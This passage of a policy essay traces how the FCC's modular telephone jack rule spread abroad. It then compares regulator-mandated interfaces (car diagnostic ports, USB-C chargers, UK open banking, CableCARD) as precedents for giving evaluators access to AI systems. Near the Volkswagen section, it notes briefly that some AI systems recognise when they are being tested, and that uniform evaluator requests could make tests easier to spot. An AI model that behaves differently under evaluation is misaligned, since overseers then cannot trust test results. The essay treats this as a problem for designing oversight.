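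The FCC wrote the technical limits itself because, in the 1970s, few people outside the telephone companies understood how customers' equipment affected the network, and no private standards body or laboratory seemed to have the right expertise. Even so, the FCC took most of the limits from the companies' own internal standards.

By 2000 there were private standards bodies and laboratories, and the rules had become slow to change. Each amendment needed a formal proceeding with public notice and comment, and new products kept arriving before the FCC could finish the process. Equipment for DSL, which carries broadband data over telephone wires, went on sale under a temporary waiver. At public meetings in July 1999, people from the industry told the FCC that all or nearly all of the technical requirements were necessary and that there still needed to be a single national set. They thought private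 bodies could take over most of the work of writing the requirements and approving equipment.

The FCC agreed in November 2000. According to its *2000 Biennial Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules and Regulations* (2001), a few pages of principles replaced about 130 pages of technical criteria. Equipment must not cause any of the four harms, and telephone companies must let customers connect equipment that complies. The FCC enforces both rules.

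Responsibility for the detail passed to a new industry body, the Administrative Council for Terminal Attachments, sponsored by two trade associations, the Telecommunications Industry Association and the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions. Accredited standards bodies write the technical criteria, and the council publishes them and keeps a database of approved equipment. The FCC presumes the published criteria are valid unless someone appeals successfully. Manufacturers no longer apply to the FCC for approval. They can get a certificate from a private certification body or issue their own declaration that a product conforms.

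The FCC reasoned that manufacturers and telephone companies both depend on a working network, so both would want sound criteria. That argument is stronger for safety than for competition, because an established company might also gain from backing criteria that newcomers find hard to meet, the kind of behaviour that had led to registration. The FCC guarded against this by requiring balanced membership on the council and hearing appeals itself.

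The same decision deleted § 68.104, the rule that had required the standard plug. The rule that replaced it covers the point where the telephone company's wiring meets the customer's. The company must provide either plain wire or a jack that conforms to the council's published criteria, so the jack's exact dimensions are now in an industry standard.

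## How did the jack spread abroad without a treaty, and where did it not?

The FCC could order only American telephone companies to install RJ11. In other countries, the body that ran the telephone network usually chose the socket, and no treaty required it to copy the American one. Even so, the six-position modular connector is now the most common telephone plug in the world, and countries as far apart as Japan, India and Chile use it at the wall. Britain, Germany and Sweden kept their own wall sockets, but the modular connector became the usual plug at the telephone end of the cord.

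### Canada borrows the American requirements

Bell Canada, which had close to 60 per cent of the country's 15.8 million telephones, long forbade customers to attach their own equipment. In November 1979 it asked its regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), to review the ban. According to the Restrictive Trade Practices Commission's *Telecommunications in Canada* (1981), an interim decision in August 1980 let customers attach a device if it met Bell Canada's requirements, was of the same class or make as Bell Canada's own equipment, or met the FCC's current requirements.

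The FCC option gave American rules legal force in Canada without any agreement between the two governments. Because the decision referred to "current" requirements, a change made in Washington could also change what Canadians were allowed to plug in. The Canadian cabinet could have overturned the decision but announced in May 1981 that it would not (*Federal Cabinet Confirms CRTC Decision Permitting Attachments to Bell System*, Canadian Competition Policy Record, 1981). In November 1982, the CRTC confirmed the policy and extended it to other telephone companies under federal control (CRTC, 1984).

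Canada also had a technical standard, CS-03, and by the 1990s a telephone that passed the American tests could fail the Canadian ones. Engineers from both countries began to reconcile the two sets of tests in 1990. Canada amended its standard in August 1996, and the FCC followed a year later with *Amendment of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (1997). The order lowered a limit on hazardous voltage from 80 to 60 volts and dropped tests for vibration, temperature and humidity, which equipment rarely failed. Manufacturers could then design and test a product once for both countries. The order took effect in April 1998, and the FCC called it a model for work with other countries in *Connection of Customer-Provided Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network* (1997).

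The North American Free Trade Agreement did play a part at this stage. The FCC wanted to remove a trade barrier that conflicted with it, and Mexico accepted a "minimal" set of network protection standards under it in February 1997. But these measures concerned electrical limits and tests, and the amendments did not change the dimensions of the plug.

### Adopters and holdouts in Europe

In the 1990s the European Commission asked the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) whether Europe could have one telephone plug. ETSI's *The technical feasibility of a harmonized plug and socket standard* (1997) describes how twenty countries connected telephones at the time. The table shows eight of them.

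| Country | Usual wall socket in ETSI's survey | Wiring between sockets |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Six-position modular | Parallel, with a third wire for the bells |
| Portugal | Six-position modular in new installations | Parallel, with a third wire for the bells |
| Norway | Eight-position modular | Line on the two middle contacts |
| Finland | National three-pole socket, with a little use of modular | Parallel, two wires |
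| Britain | National socket | Parallel, with a third wire for the bells |
| France | National eight-pole socket | Parallel, with a third wire for the bells |
| Germany | National six-pole socket | One telephone at a time |
| Sweden | National four-pin socket | One telephone at a time |

Ireland's entry specifies a "Western Electric Modular Socket", so the design was evidently Bell's. Older Irish telephones were wired in permanently or had plugs like those on headphones. The date of the change is less certain. In a discussion that pauluk started on an electricians' forum in 2002, a member called djk placed it in the late 1970s or early 1980s, when the Irish telephone service was modernising its network. djk was recalling events from some twenty years earlier, and had just used the official specification to correct another member's memory of how Ireland wired the socket. If djk's date is right,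 Ireland adopted the connector within a few years of the FCC's order, while its engineers were replacing old equipment anyway.

Until 1988, the company that served Lisbon and Oporto let customers plug only telephones it had supplied into its standard socket. A Portuguese regulation that came into force on 1 January 1988 introduced a national six-pin modular plug and socket for single telephones, and made them compulsory in new installations after a transition of at most 30 months. ETSI's drawings show the same kind of plug in Denmark and Spain. Counting Finland, five European countries had this kind of plug two decades after the FCC's order.

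Britain chose a new plug even though the American one was already available. British Telecom tried out a plug and socket in Taunton and Carlisle early in 1981 and, according to *Get plugged in*, an online history of the scheme, introduced them nationally for homes at the end of the year. The British plug is also small and plastic, with a clip, but it doesn't fit an American socket. Sweden and Germany could point to their millions of working sockets as a reason to keep their own designs, but Britain was about to install a new kind in every home anyway.

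National sockets also crossed borders without a treaty. Algeria, Tunisia, Senegal and Madagascar use the French plug, and Cyprus, Botswana and the United Arab Emirates use the British one. Countries of the Eastern bloc used a Polish design. Past rule by Britain or France didn't determine which plug a country uses, though, since India, Pakistan and Nigeria use the modular connector. Some countries switched to modular jacks later. A member of the electricians' forum recalled that Colombia and Venezuela once had a telephone plug with two round pins, about the size of a European mains plug, and that new buildings there had modular jacks by 2002.

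### Did the wiring decide the plug?

Some national sockets did things that RJ11 could not. In a German or Swedish home, lifting one handset cut off the other telephones, so nobody could listen in from another room. The line ran through the telephone plugged into the first socket and back out through the same plug to the next socket. Lifting the handset opened a switch in the telephone that broke the onward connection. If the first socket was empty, a switch inside it connected the line to the others. An ordinary RJ11 socket has no such switch, and RJ11 telephones connect side by side across the line, so anyone can listen in on an extension.

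ETSI notes that privacy laws were a reason for some of these systems. Swedish law once forbade wiring that allowed eavesdropping between extensions. To adopt the RJ11 socket, a country with such a law would have had to change the law or design a modular version with a switch in it.

British sockets had a third wire to deal with a different problem. An old rotary telephone dials by interrupting the line current, once for the digit 1, twice for 2 and so on, and these pulses can make the bells of other telephones in the house tinkle. The third wire joined the bells so that a telephone could silence them while it dialled.

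But Ireland used a bell wire too, and ran it through the American connector. ETSI gives a single telephone circuit that works on British, Irish, Portuguese and Cypriot lines. The same telephone could therefore serve Britain and Ireland with a different plug on the cord, so the bell wire can't explain why Britain rejected the modular socket. Finland kept its national three-pole socket even though it had the simplest wiring of all, two wires with every telephone in parallel, as in the United States. Wiring gave Germany and Sweden a technical reason to refuse RJ11, but elsewhere it left the choice of plug largely open.

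### Modular at the telephone, national at the wall

Regulators cared mostly about the wall end of a telephone cord. Manufacturers were free to choose the connector at the telephone end, and they settled on the modular one even for countries that had refused it. A British cord typically has a British plug for the wall and a modular plug for the telephone, and German cords pair a German wall plug with a modular one in the same way. Most telephone equipment sold in Sweden comes with a modular socket and an adapter for the Swedish wall socket.

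This arrangement lets a factory build one telephone body for many countries and pack the right cord for each one. One drawback, which pauluk pointed out in 2002, is that if someone unplugs the cord from the telephone but leaves it plugged into the wall, the contacts on the loose plug carry up to 50 volts, and more than 90 when a call comes in. Some British makers shortened the clip at the telephone end so that nobody could remove the plug without a tool.

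ETSI recommended the same method in reverse for any future European plug. A household could plug a lead with the old national plug into its existing socket and run new sockets from the other end. Old and new telephones would work side by side, and the telephone company wouldn't have to change its own wiring.

### A plug that fitted did not make a telephone legal

A traveller could carry an American telephone to Ireland, plug it in and make a call. Selling that telephone there was harder, because each country had its own rules on what could be connected. An ETSI specification known as NET 4 set out common European tests for equipment on ordinary telephone lines, but it also allowed for requirements that a country needed because of "historical network peculiarities". There were many such requirements. The general European standard, *Attachments to the Public Switched Telephone Network (PSTN)*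 (2002), runs to 992 pages in its Slovak edition, compared with 112 for the FCC's first registration rules.

The signals could also differ. According to djk, the Irish network used a long first ring to signal that the caller's number would follow, while British Telecom reversed the polarity of the line. A British telephone with the right adapter would ring in Ireland, but its caller display might stay blank.

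European regulators also cared about how a telephone sounded. A network has a transmission plan, which divides the permitted loss of volume between telephones, lines and exchanges so that speech arrives neither too loud nor too faint. American registration did not cover sound quality unless it harmed other people's calls. ETSI was trying to make European telephones perform alike, and it worried about "unapproved but widely available terminals" built for plans used outside Europe.

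ETSI concluded that a European plug should not help people connect these telephones, and preferred a design that differed from every existing national one. It would accept a known connector only if makers changed its shape enough to keep out incompatible equipment. ETSI saw the stock of cheap telephones that would fit a connector as a reason to avoid it, although economists usually treat a large stock of compatible products as the main attraction of a standard. It didn't name American telephones or RJ11, but few other products match its description.

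Engineers also had a more practical worry about damaged equipment. ETSI considered using the eight-position modular connector for everything, since ISDN, a digital telephone service, already used it. It decided against this because an ISDN device would almost certainly burn out if plugged into an ordinary telephone line, and in ETSI's experience people plug equipment into any socket it fits.

The report found no major technical obstacle to a common plug. It still advised against further work until the economic and regulatory consequences were clear, and said the matter did not seem to be a priority. The modular connector later reached France and Germany by another route, as the eight-position socket that both countries now use for telephone and data in newer installations.

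### What carried the connector abroad?

The FCC's order is the obvious explanation for the jack's spread abroad, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the Bell System, which had already installed millions of the small jacks. A foreign engineer looking at the United States in 1978 would have seen a cheap connector in wide use and might not have known or cared that a regulator had required it.

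The cord between a telephone's base and its handset uses a smaller, four-position modular connector, which Bell also developed. The FCC never listed this connector in its rules, because it doesn't connect to the telephone line, and no other regulator had much reason to require it. It still became the usual handset connector around the world, so Bell's designs could evidently spread without a mandate. The comparison with the line jack is imperfect, though, because a factory already equipped to make six-position plugs for the American market could easily make four-position ones too, and the FCC's order may have lowered the price of both.

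Low cost better explains why countries adopted the connector at the telephone end of the cord than why they adopted it at the wall. The connector was as cheap for Britain as for Ireland, but of the two only Ireland used it for wall sockets. AT&T's patent licences removed a possible obstacle to making the parts abroad, but they gave no country a reason to use them.

The jack probably spread partly through exports of telephones and especially modems, which people carried between countries with their portable computers. ETSI expected a common plug to make such equipment easier to use abroad. But exports and low cost would both lead to modular sockets on the backs of telephones, so the presence of those sockets alone doesn't show which was responsible.

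Formal standards came too late to start the jack's spread abroad, but they gave later adopters something to cite other than another country's law. The international standard that CSA Group sells for the eight-position connector covers ISDN, which arrived well after the 1976 order. It explains some later choices, such as Norway's wall socket, which follows the European version of that standard. South Korea now specifies modular connectors that comply with TIA-1096-A, the standard that ACTA, the American industry council, requires makers to cite for plugs and jacks.

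Better records could settle more of this. If the Irish specification for the socket dates from before July 1976, the FCC's order can't have caused it. Western Electric's licence reports would show which foreign firms made the parts, and when. If old catalogues show that Japanese or Taiwanese makers first fitted modular sockets only to models for the American market, the mandate looks important. If the first models with these sockets were for sale at home, price is the more likely reason.

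On present evidence, the connector's low cost and Bell's early lead can explain most of what happened at the telephone end. The order contributed by making all the American telephone companies a single market for one plug and by stopping AT&T from withholding the design. Canada's regulator is the only foreign one with a document that adopts the FCC's requirements by name.

### When is it worth changing the sockets?

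A country that adopts a foreign connector can buy telephones from a larger pool of makers and pay less for them. In return, it has to replace its old sockets, and its own telephone makers lose a barrier that kept competitors out. It gains from the change if

N × s > (M × c) ÷ T + P

where N is the number of telephones people buy each year and s is the saving on each. M is the number of old sockets, c is the cost of changing one, and T is the number of years over which the country spreads that cost. P is what the protection is worth each year to domestic makers. For simplicity, the formula ignores interest.

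The figures in this example are invented. The adopter is a small country where most telephones are wired in permanently, so it has few sockets to replace. The holdout is a large country with a socket in nearly every home and a telephone industry big enough to produce cheaply for its own market.

| Invented figures | Adopter | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones bought each year | 200,000 | 3 million |
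| Saving per telephone | $6 | $1.50 |
| **Total saving per year** | **$1.2 million** | **$4.5 million** |
| Old sockets to change, at $15 each | 300,000 | 20 million |
| Cost of sockets per year, over 20 years | $225,000 | $15 million |
| Protection given up, per year | $200,000 | $5 million |
| **Total cost per year** | **$425,000** | **$20 million** |

The adopter gains $775,000 a year by changing. The holdout would lose $15.5 million, and would break even only if it saved about $6.67 on each telephone. The saving may grow as other countries adopt the connector and production increases, so changing may become worthwhile for a country that was right to refuse a decade earlier.

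A cheaper option for the holdout is to keep its wall sockets and let makers put a modular socket on the telephone and supply a cord with a national plug at the wall end. If the special cord costs an extra 75 cents, each telephone is still 75 cents cheaper than before, and the country saves $2.25 million a year. Its approval rules can still protect domestic makers. This is roughly what happened in Britain, Germany and Sweden.

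The model treats a country as one decision-maker, but the people who chose the socket often had their own interests. A telephone administration that rented out telephones could lose income if customers were able to buy them in shops, and it didn't share in the customers' savings. In Canada, an official investigation found that Bell Canada bought from its own manufacturing subsidiary, Northern Electric, when other suppliers' prices were no better. Such a company would put a high value on P and a low one on s. Timing also matters. A country that is rebuilding its network, as Ireland was, has to buy new sockets anyway, so choosing the American one adds almost no cost.

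### The Brussels and California effects

Two theories describe how one government's rules can spread without a treaty. The political scientist David Vogel named the first, the California effect, in *Trading Up* (1995). American law allows California to set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and car makers have to meet them to sell there. German firms that had already built cleaner cars for the American market then supported stricter limits in Europe, which would burden their French and Italian competitors more than themselves. In Vogel's account, the rule spreads partly through politics, because exporters who already comply want their rivals at home to bear the same cost.

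Anu Bradford, a law professor, made a broader claim about the European Union in a 2012 article and in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). A company that sells in Europe must follow European rules there. If making two versions costs more than making every unit to the European standard, the company follows the European rules everywhere. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. When foreign governments then pass similar laws, often because those companies ask for them, she calls it the de jure effect.

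She gives five conditions. The market must be too large for firms to give up. The regulator must have the expertise and powers to enforce its rules. The rules must be strict, and they must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, it must be impractical for firms to produce to different standards for different markets.

The jack meets some of these conditions easily. No large telephone maker wanted to give up the American market, the FCC could refuse to register a product, and American households weren't going to move abroad to avoid the standard.

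A car that meets California's exhaust limits is also legal wherever the limits are looser, so a carmaker can build to the strictest rule and sell everywhere. The telephone jack differs because plug designs can't be ranked by strictness. An American plug doesn't fit a British socket even if it follows the FCC's rules exactly, and no single design satisfies both countries. AI testing could involve both kinds of rule. A developer that gives evaluators extensive access everywhere would also satisfy countries that ask for less, but if two countries required different message formats, no single format would satisfy both.

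The last condition, on splitting production, explains the mixed outcome fairly well. Designing a different telephone for each country is expensive, but packing a different cord is very cheap. Bradford's theory would therefore predict a uniform telephone with a local wall plug, which is what makers sold in much of Europe.

Critics of the Brussels effect have two main complaints, and both apply to the jack. One is that firms split their products more often than the theory suggests. Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer, in *When Cooperation Fails* (2009), describe the long dispute over genetically modified crops, in which American rules stayed permissive despite Europe's restrictions and the size of its market. The telephone cord is a small example of such a split, since it let manufacturers serve the American market without changing the wall sockets in Britain or Germany.

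The other complaint is that similar rules in two countries do not show that one copied the other, since both may have responded to the same problem or bought the same technology. Canada's 1980 decision answers this complaint because it names the FCC. The 1997 changes also fit Vogel's account, as Northern Telecom, the renamed Northern Electric, supported them on the ground that manufacturers would need to design and test to only one set of standards. The only evidence for Ireland is a modular socket with Western Electric's name attached, which suggests the influence of Bell's product at least as much as that of the FCC's rule.

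## Which other interfaces fixed by regulators spread, and which failed?

The FCC had an easy start with telephone jacks because Bell had already installed millions of them. Regulators have also fixed interfaces for cars, chargers, bank accounts and cable television, sometimes when much less was already in place. The diagnostic port in cars is the closest precedent for AI evaluation because its purpose is to let outsiders inspect a product.

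### The diagnostic port in cars

A worn catalytic converter can make a car's exhaust much dirtier without changing how the car drives, so the owner may never notice. In September 1989 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) adopted a rule requiring manufacturers to build fault detection into the car. The system, called OBD II (for on-board diagnostics), had to monitor misfires, catalysts, oxygen sensors, fuel systems and all the powertrain electronics that could affect emissions. CARB phased it in from the 1994 model year and required it on essentially all new cars and light trucks from the 1996 model year. The California Code of Regulations also required a standard electrical connector for reading the faults the car had stored.

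Committees of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) wrote the detailed specifications, and CARB made them binding by citing them in its rule. Separate documents cover the connector, the mechanic's scan tool, and the requests the tool can send.

The car's diagnostic connector has 16 contacts and sits under the dashboard on the driver's side. One contact supplies power from the car's battery, so a simple tool doesn't need its own power supply. When the tool sends request number 3, the car replies with its stored fault codes, each a letter and four characters. In P0301, the P stands for powertrain, the 0 marks a code that SAE has defined, and the rest means a misfire in cylinder 1. P0301 means the same in a Ford and a Toyota. Manufacturers define the codes that start with P1, and two manufacturers can use the same one for different faults. These codes let manufacturers report faults that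 the common list doesn't cover, but a mechanic needs the manufacturer's documents to interpret them.

At first, General Motors, Ford and most foreign carmakers sent data through the same connector by different electrical methods, so a general-purpose scan tool had to try each in turn. American rules didn't require a single method until the 2008 models, more than a decade after the common plug. Until then, the port was useful because toolmakers built converters to handle the different methods.

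Manufacturers had to let anyone with a scan tool read a car's emissions fault codes, including independent mechanics, state inspectors and owners. A code describes a symptom and may not identify the broken part. The Environmental Protection Agency argued in the Federal Register (1995), the US government's official journal, that emission controls would work as planned only if technicians could repair them, and that repairs required the manufacturers' information. Drivers can also erase the codes just before a test, so federal inspection rules, reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, require test equipment to check whether the car has finished its self-checks as well as to fit the standard plug.

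The port spread quickly. In 1990 Congress told the EPA to require diagnostics nationwide, and the EPA let manufacturers comply by meeting California's rule, an option it was still updating in 2005 (Federal Register). The European Union required a version with the same connector and standard codes on new petrol models from 2000 and diesel ones from 2003. Manufacturers couldn't sell new cars in these markets without the port, and they had little reason to design a different one for each market. By the time Europe acted, the specification, tools and trained mechanics already existed.

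California has also required the connector in electric cars, starting with 2026 models. It gives access to data about things like the battery. "It's the same connector, same communications protocol, but it's not OBD," a CARB official told InsideEVs, a news site. Car makers can now also collect data from their cars wirelessly, without using the port. Massachusetts voters approved a law in 2020 to give independent mechanics access to this wireless data, and the manufacturers fought it in court for years.

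### What the port missed at Volkswagen

In 2013 researchers from West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with emissions-measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had commissioned the work. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had met the limit on rollers in the California Air Resources Board's laboratory.

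CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain. The company blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for new software, but when CARB retested them in 2015, they still polluted too much on the road. CARB then devised a laboratory test that repeatedly ran one part of the official driving cycle, and the pollution rose as the test went on. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the official test. According to the EPA, it did so using the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the full emission controls during a test and weakened them at other times. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

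The diagnostic port did not reveal the cheating because it reports the results of the car's own diagnostic program, which Volkswagen controlled. A car with cheating software could return "no faults" in the standard format, just as a compliant car could. The researchers found the cheating by measuring the exhaust directly, with instruments Volkswagen did not control. CARB could pursue the finding because it also had the power, set out separately from the connector rule, to test any production vehicle certified for sale in the state.

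European regulators added a road test with portable equipment for new car models from 2017. Some AI systems also recognise tests, and a common interface wouldn't prevent that. It might make tests easier to recognise if every evaluator's requests looked alike and differed from those of ordinary users.

### The common charger

In 2009 the largest phone makers voluntarily agreed with the European Commission that their phones would charge through a micro-USB connector. The agreement allowed adapters, so Apple kept its own socket and sold an adapter for it. In November 2022 the EU replaced this voluntary approach with a directive.

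The European Commission's *Market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026) sets out what the directive requires. Devices must have a USB-C socket, and those that need more than 15 watts must use USB Power Delivery, a common method of fast charging. Shops must offer the device without a charger, and labels must show its charging requirements and whether a charger is included. The requirements have covered phones, tablets, cameras, headphones and similar devices since 28 December 2024, and laptops since 28 April 2026.

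The USB Implementers Forum, an industry group whose members included Apple, had published the USB-C specification in 2014. The EU cites the version adopted as a European standard. Under USB Power Delivery, the charging protocol, the charger lists the voltages and currents it can supply, the device requests one, and the charger switches to it. A charger and a phone of different ages can therefore use any setting they both support. The group raised the maximum power from 100 to 240 watts without changing the plug.

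This rule requires manufacturers to give up very little compared with the car port. They must let customers use other firms' chargers, but outsiders learn nothing about the inside of the device. Apple's main loss was control over the accessories for its own socket. It switched the iPhone to USB-C in September 2023, fifteen months before the deadline and in every country at once, as Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect would predict.

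Most other phone makers had already switched, so the law mainly affected the holdouts. Among devices the law didn't cover, a study for the Commission of products on sale in 2023 found USB-C sockets on 11 of 17 drones and 8 of 20 virtual-reality headsets, but on only 4 of 63 wearables such as smartwatches and none of 31 remote-controlled toys. Makers said that watches were too small for the socket, that toothbrushes got too wet, and that toy safety standards required a charger in the box. The Commission accepts the last two reasons and would leave toothbrushes and toys out of the law, but it thinks watches could comply through their charging pads.

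Charging can fail even when the plug fits. More than 60 per cent of device owners in the study had trouble at least once when charging with something other than the supplied charger. The Commission attributes such problems to products that don't fully follow the USB specifications. A law that requires the socket can't ensure that every maker implements the rest of the specifications properly. Epoch AI had the same kind of failure when a reasoning setting it used didn't reach a model.

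The directive's gains are modest. Its supporters said that Europeans throw away or leave unused 11,000 tonnes of chargers each year and that the rules could save consumers about €250 million a year, figures that the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's 'common charging' rules now in force* (2025) repeats. The Commission estimates that extending the rules to wearables would save consumers about €52 million a year and cost manufacturers €23 million. It would also add 116 tonnes of electronic waste a year, because most wearables already come without a charger and makers would have to replace their charging pads.

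### Britain's open banking order

For years, people who wanted an app to analyse their spending had to give it their bank password. The app logged in as the customer and copied what was on the screen, a practice known as screen scraping. The bank couldn't easily tell the app from the customer, and the app could see and do everything the customer could.

In February 2017 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered the nine largest banks to offer an API through which any authorised firm the customer chooses can read account data and make payments. The firm's app sends the customer to the bank's own login page, where the customer chooses what to share. The bank then gives the app a token, a string of characters that works only for the accounts and actions the customer has approved. The app never receives the password, and the customer can cancel the token. A developer could grant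 an evaluator limited access to a model in much the same way.

The CMA told the nine banks to set up and pay for a company, Open Banking Limited, to write the standards, maintain them and publish them free of charge. A trustee, whose appointment the CMA had to approve, would settle disagreements and check that the banks complied. *Open Banking Lessons Learned Review* (Baker, 2022), written for the CMA by one of its independent directors, credits this arrangement with much of open banking's technical success. Nobody in 2017 could have specified the whole API, and if the CMA had written the specification into its order, it would have had to amend the order each time the design changed.

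The arrangement was also expensive and badly run. The CMA had expected the company and trustee to cost no more than £20 million over about two years, but they cost more than £150 million. One person was both the trustee and the company's chair, responsible for managing the company and for policing the banks that paid for it. For most of that person's tenure, the board had two members. After a complaint about bullying and conflicts of interest, an independent investigation found in 2021 that the trustee hadn't ensured proper management. Baker concludes that the CMA underestimated the project from the start and missed chances to reconsider it as deadlines slipped. The original deadline was January 2018, but by October 2023 seven of the nine banks had finished. The CMA later confirmed that the other two, Allied Irish Bank and Bank of Ireland, had too.

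Joachim's *Open banking in 2025* reports that customers made 351 million payments through the API in 2025, 57 per cent more than the year before. Open Banking Limited counted 2.81 billion requests and 18.81 million user connections in June 2026. The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* notes that someone who connects accounts at three banks counts three times, so the number of people is smaller. These figures measure traffic, but the CMA's aim was to make banks compete harder, and customers could use the API heavily without ever changing banks.

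Abroad, the idea spread much further than the specification. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The Global State of Open Banking and Open Finance* (2024) found open banking live or planned in 95 jurisdictions, with no single model among them. The schemes in Britain, the EU, Australia and Hong Kong began with notable similarities and then grew apart:

- The EU required banks to give access but set no single API, and industry groups wrote several competing ones.
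- Australia wrote its own standards and extended the scheme to energy companies.
- India, where many people had no bank account, built its system around a national digital identity and licensed intermediaries that handle consent.
- New Zealand's banking industry started from the British specification and adapted it. MBIE's *Standards for the Consumer Data Right*, from the country's business ministry, records that a version became part of binding standards on 1 December 2025.

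The United States chose to let its consumer finance regulator approve private bodies that would write the standards, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment*. The regulator finished its open banking rule in October 2024, but a court blocked enforcement, and the first deadline passed in April 2026 without effect. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) describes "a rule that exists on paper, but not in practice". By August 2026 the regulator had sent a new proposal to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026).

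The Cambridge researchers also compared regulator-led schemes with market-driven ones. Out of six types of data, customers could actually share an average of 2.69 under the regulator-led schemes and 1.75 under the market-driven ones. This suggests that compulsion helps, although countries with strong regulators may differ in other ways too.

A worldwide specification would have done little for the banks, because most retail customers have accounts in one country, and each country has its own payment system and identity checks. App makers that work in several countries would gain, but they can buy converters from firms that specialise in connecting to banks. Car makers, however, sell nearly the same car everywhere and save money by fitting one port. AI developers resemble car makers in that they usually offer the same API to customers in many countries.

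### The FCC's CableCARD

Most American cable subscribers rented a set-top box from the cable company, as an earlier generation had rented telephones. In 1996 Congress told the FCC to create a retail market for these boxes. The FCC's *Implementation of Section 304 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (2010) says that lawmakers cited the lively trade in equipment that customers could plug into the telephone network. The FCC's 1998 rules gave subscribers a right to attach any harmless device that didn't steal service. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Rules for Retail Availability of Navigation Devices* (1998) notes that the FCC modelled this right on telephone deregulation.

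Cable companies scramble their channels, however, so a box needs secret keys as well as a plug. The FCC told the companies to separate the part that handles the keys from the rest of the box, but left the design to negotiation. The cable and electronics industries agreed on one in 2002, and the FCC made it compulsory the following year. A subscriber would buy a television or recorder in a shop and insert a small card from the cable company, called a CableCARD, which unscrambled only the channels the subscriber had paid for.

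Like AT&T's connecting arrangement, the card was a device that competitors' products needed and only the network's owner supplied. To give cable companies a reason to make the cards work well, the FCC required them to use the cards in their own rented boxes too, starting in July 2007.

By 2010 the cable companies had put more than 22.75 million of the cards into their own boxes, but customers were using only 531,000 in equipment they had bought in shops. Electronics makers had certified 605 models of televisions and other devices for the card, but only 37 of those after the 2007 rule took effect, and most manufacturers had given up on it.

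The FCC found two main reasons. The 2002 design worked in only one direction, so a television with a card could receive channels but couldn't send a request back. Its owner couldn't order a film or use the cable company's programme guide. Then some companies began to send certain channels only when a subscriber's box requested them, and televisions with cards lost those channels. The two industries were supposed to agree on a two-way version, but the FCC concluded in June 2007 that the talks were failing. The largest cable companies and several electronics makers reached a deal about a year later, by which time many manufacturers had lost interest.

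Installation was the other problem. Rented boxes arrived with the card inside, but customers who bought their own equipment often had to wait for a cable company technician, and the visits frequently went badly. The FCC couldn't tell whether the technicians lacked practice or the companies were reluctant to help a competitor. Litton had complained of similar treatment from AT&T.

In 2010 the FCC required cable companies to let customers install CableCARDs themselves, to charge them fairly and to give their equipment access to the channels it had lost. These rules came too late to make much difference. In April 2016, Multichannel News' *CableCARDs in MSO-Supplied Boxes Hold Steady at 55M* counted 621,400 cards in shop-bought equipment and 55 million in the companies' own boxes. The cable industry's trade association had estimated that using cards in rented boxes would cost more than $1 billion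 within three years, according to Next TV's *Operators' CableCard Box Tally Tops 21 Million*. That comes to roughly $1,900 for each of the 520,000 cards then supplied for customers' own equipment, though the association opposed the rule.

A federal appeals court had already ended the mandate in 2013. The FCC's 2003 orders had set the card standard and also restricted how far television providers could limit recording. The court ruled that the FCC had no authority to impose the recording rules on satellite companies, and it struck down the card standard as well because the FCC had argued that the two were inseparable.

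The FCC's *Expanding Consumers’ Video Navigation Choices* (2020) removed the remaining duties to support the cards. By then, customers of the four largest cable companies had 456,000 cards in their own equipment, down from 528,000 in 2017. The FCC attributed part of this decline to apps, which let subscribers watch cable channels on their own phones and televisions. Apps can explain the fall after 2016, but the cards were already failing in 2010, before most subscribers had any such app. Apps also didn't fully give Congress what it wanted. Subscribers can choose their own screen, but the cable company writes the app, so an outside firm still can't connect a better programme guide. Evaluators would be in a similar position if an AI developer offered them a finished testing tool instead of letting them connect their own harnesses.

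### Conditions for success

CableCARD differs from the other three interfaces on four points.

| Condition | Car port | USB-C | Open banking | CableCARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interface carries what its users need | Yes, for emissions faults | Yes | Yes, both data and payments | No, one direction only |
| Users can connect without the owner's staff | Yes | Yes | Yes, once authorised | Often not, until 2010 |
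| Someone keeps the specification up to date | SAE and regulators | Industry group | Company the banks fund | Two-way version came late |
| Users have no easier alternative | Yes | Yes, once the law applied | Yes, since screen scraping was riskier | No, rented boxes and later apps |

Some likely explanations don't distinguish the interfaces that spread from those that failed. A regulator made all four compulsory. Industry engineers designed the CableCARD, as they did the car port and USB-C. The cable companies had a business reason to want the CableCARD to fail, but so did the banks, which had to open their customers' accounts to competitors, and the car makers, whose dealers compete with independent garages.

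Four cases can't prove that these conditions matter, especially since they are well-known examples rather than a random sample and only one failed. That one, CableCARD, fell short on all four conditions, so we can't tell which shortfall was decisive or whether an interface could succeed despite just one. It is also easy to find differences once the outcome is known. Open banking counts as a success here even though it ran more than five years late and cost over seven times its budget. A better test would include interfaces that met all four conditions and still failed.

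The evidence for the first two conditions is stronger than the number of cases suggests, because the FCC traced the loss of channels and the failed installations to particular features of the CableCARD system in 2010, while it was still trying to save it. The evidence for the other two comes mostly from comparing the cases. Open banking suggests that a funded body can keep an interface current, but its costs show that regulators should plan for that body to operate long after the first deadline.

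## What must an evaluator be able to reach inside a developer's system?

An evaluator can learn a good deal about a model just by sending it questions and reading the answers. But to assess some risks, the evaluator needs access to more, such as the model's written reasoning, a copy without safeguards, the numbers inside the model, or the people who trained it. The developer controls access to all of these, and each could also be useful to a thief or a competitor.

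### Questions and answers

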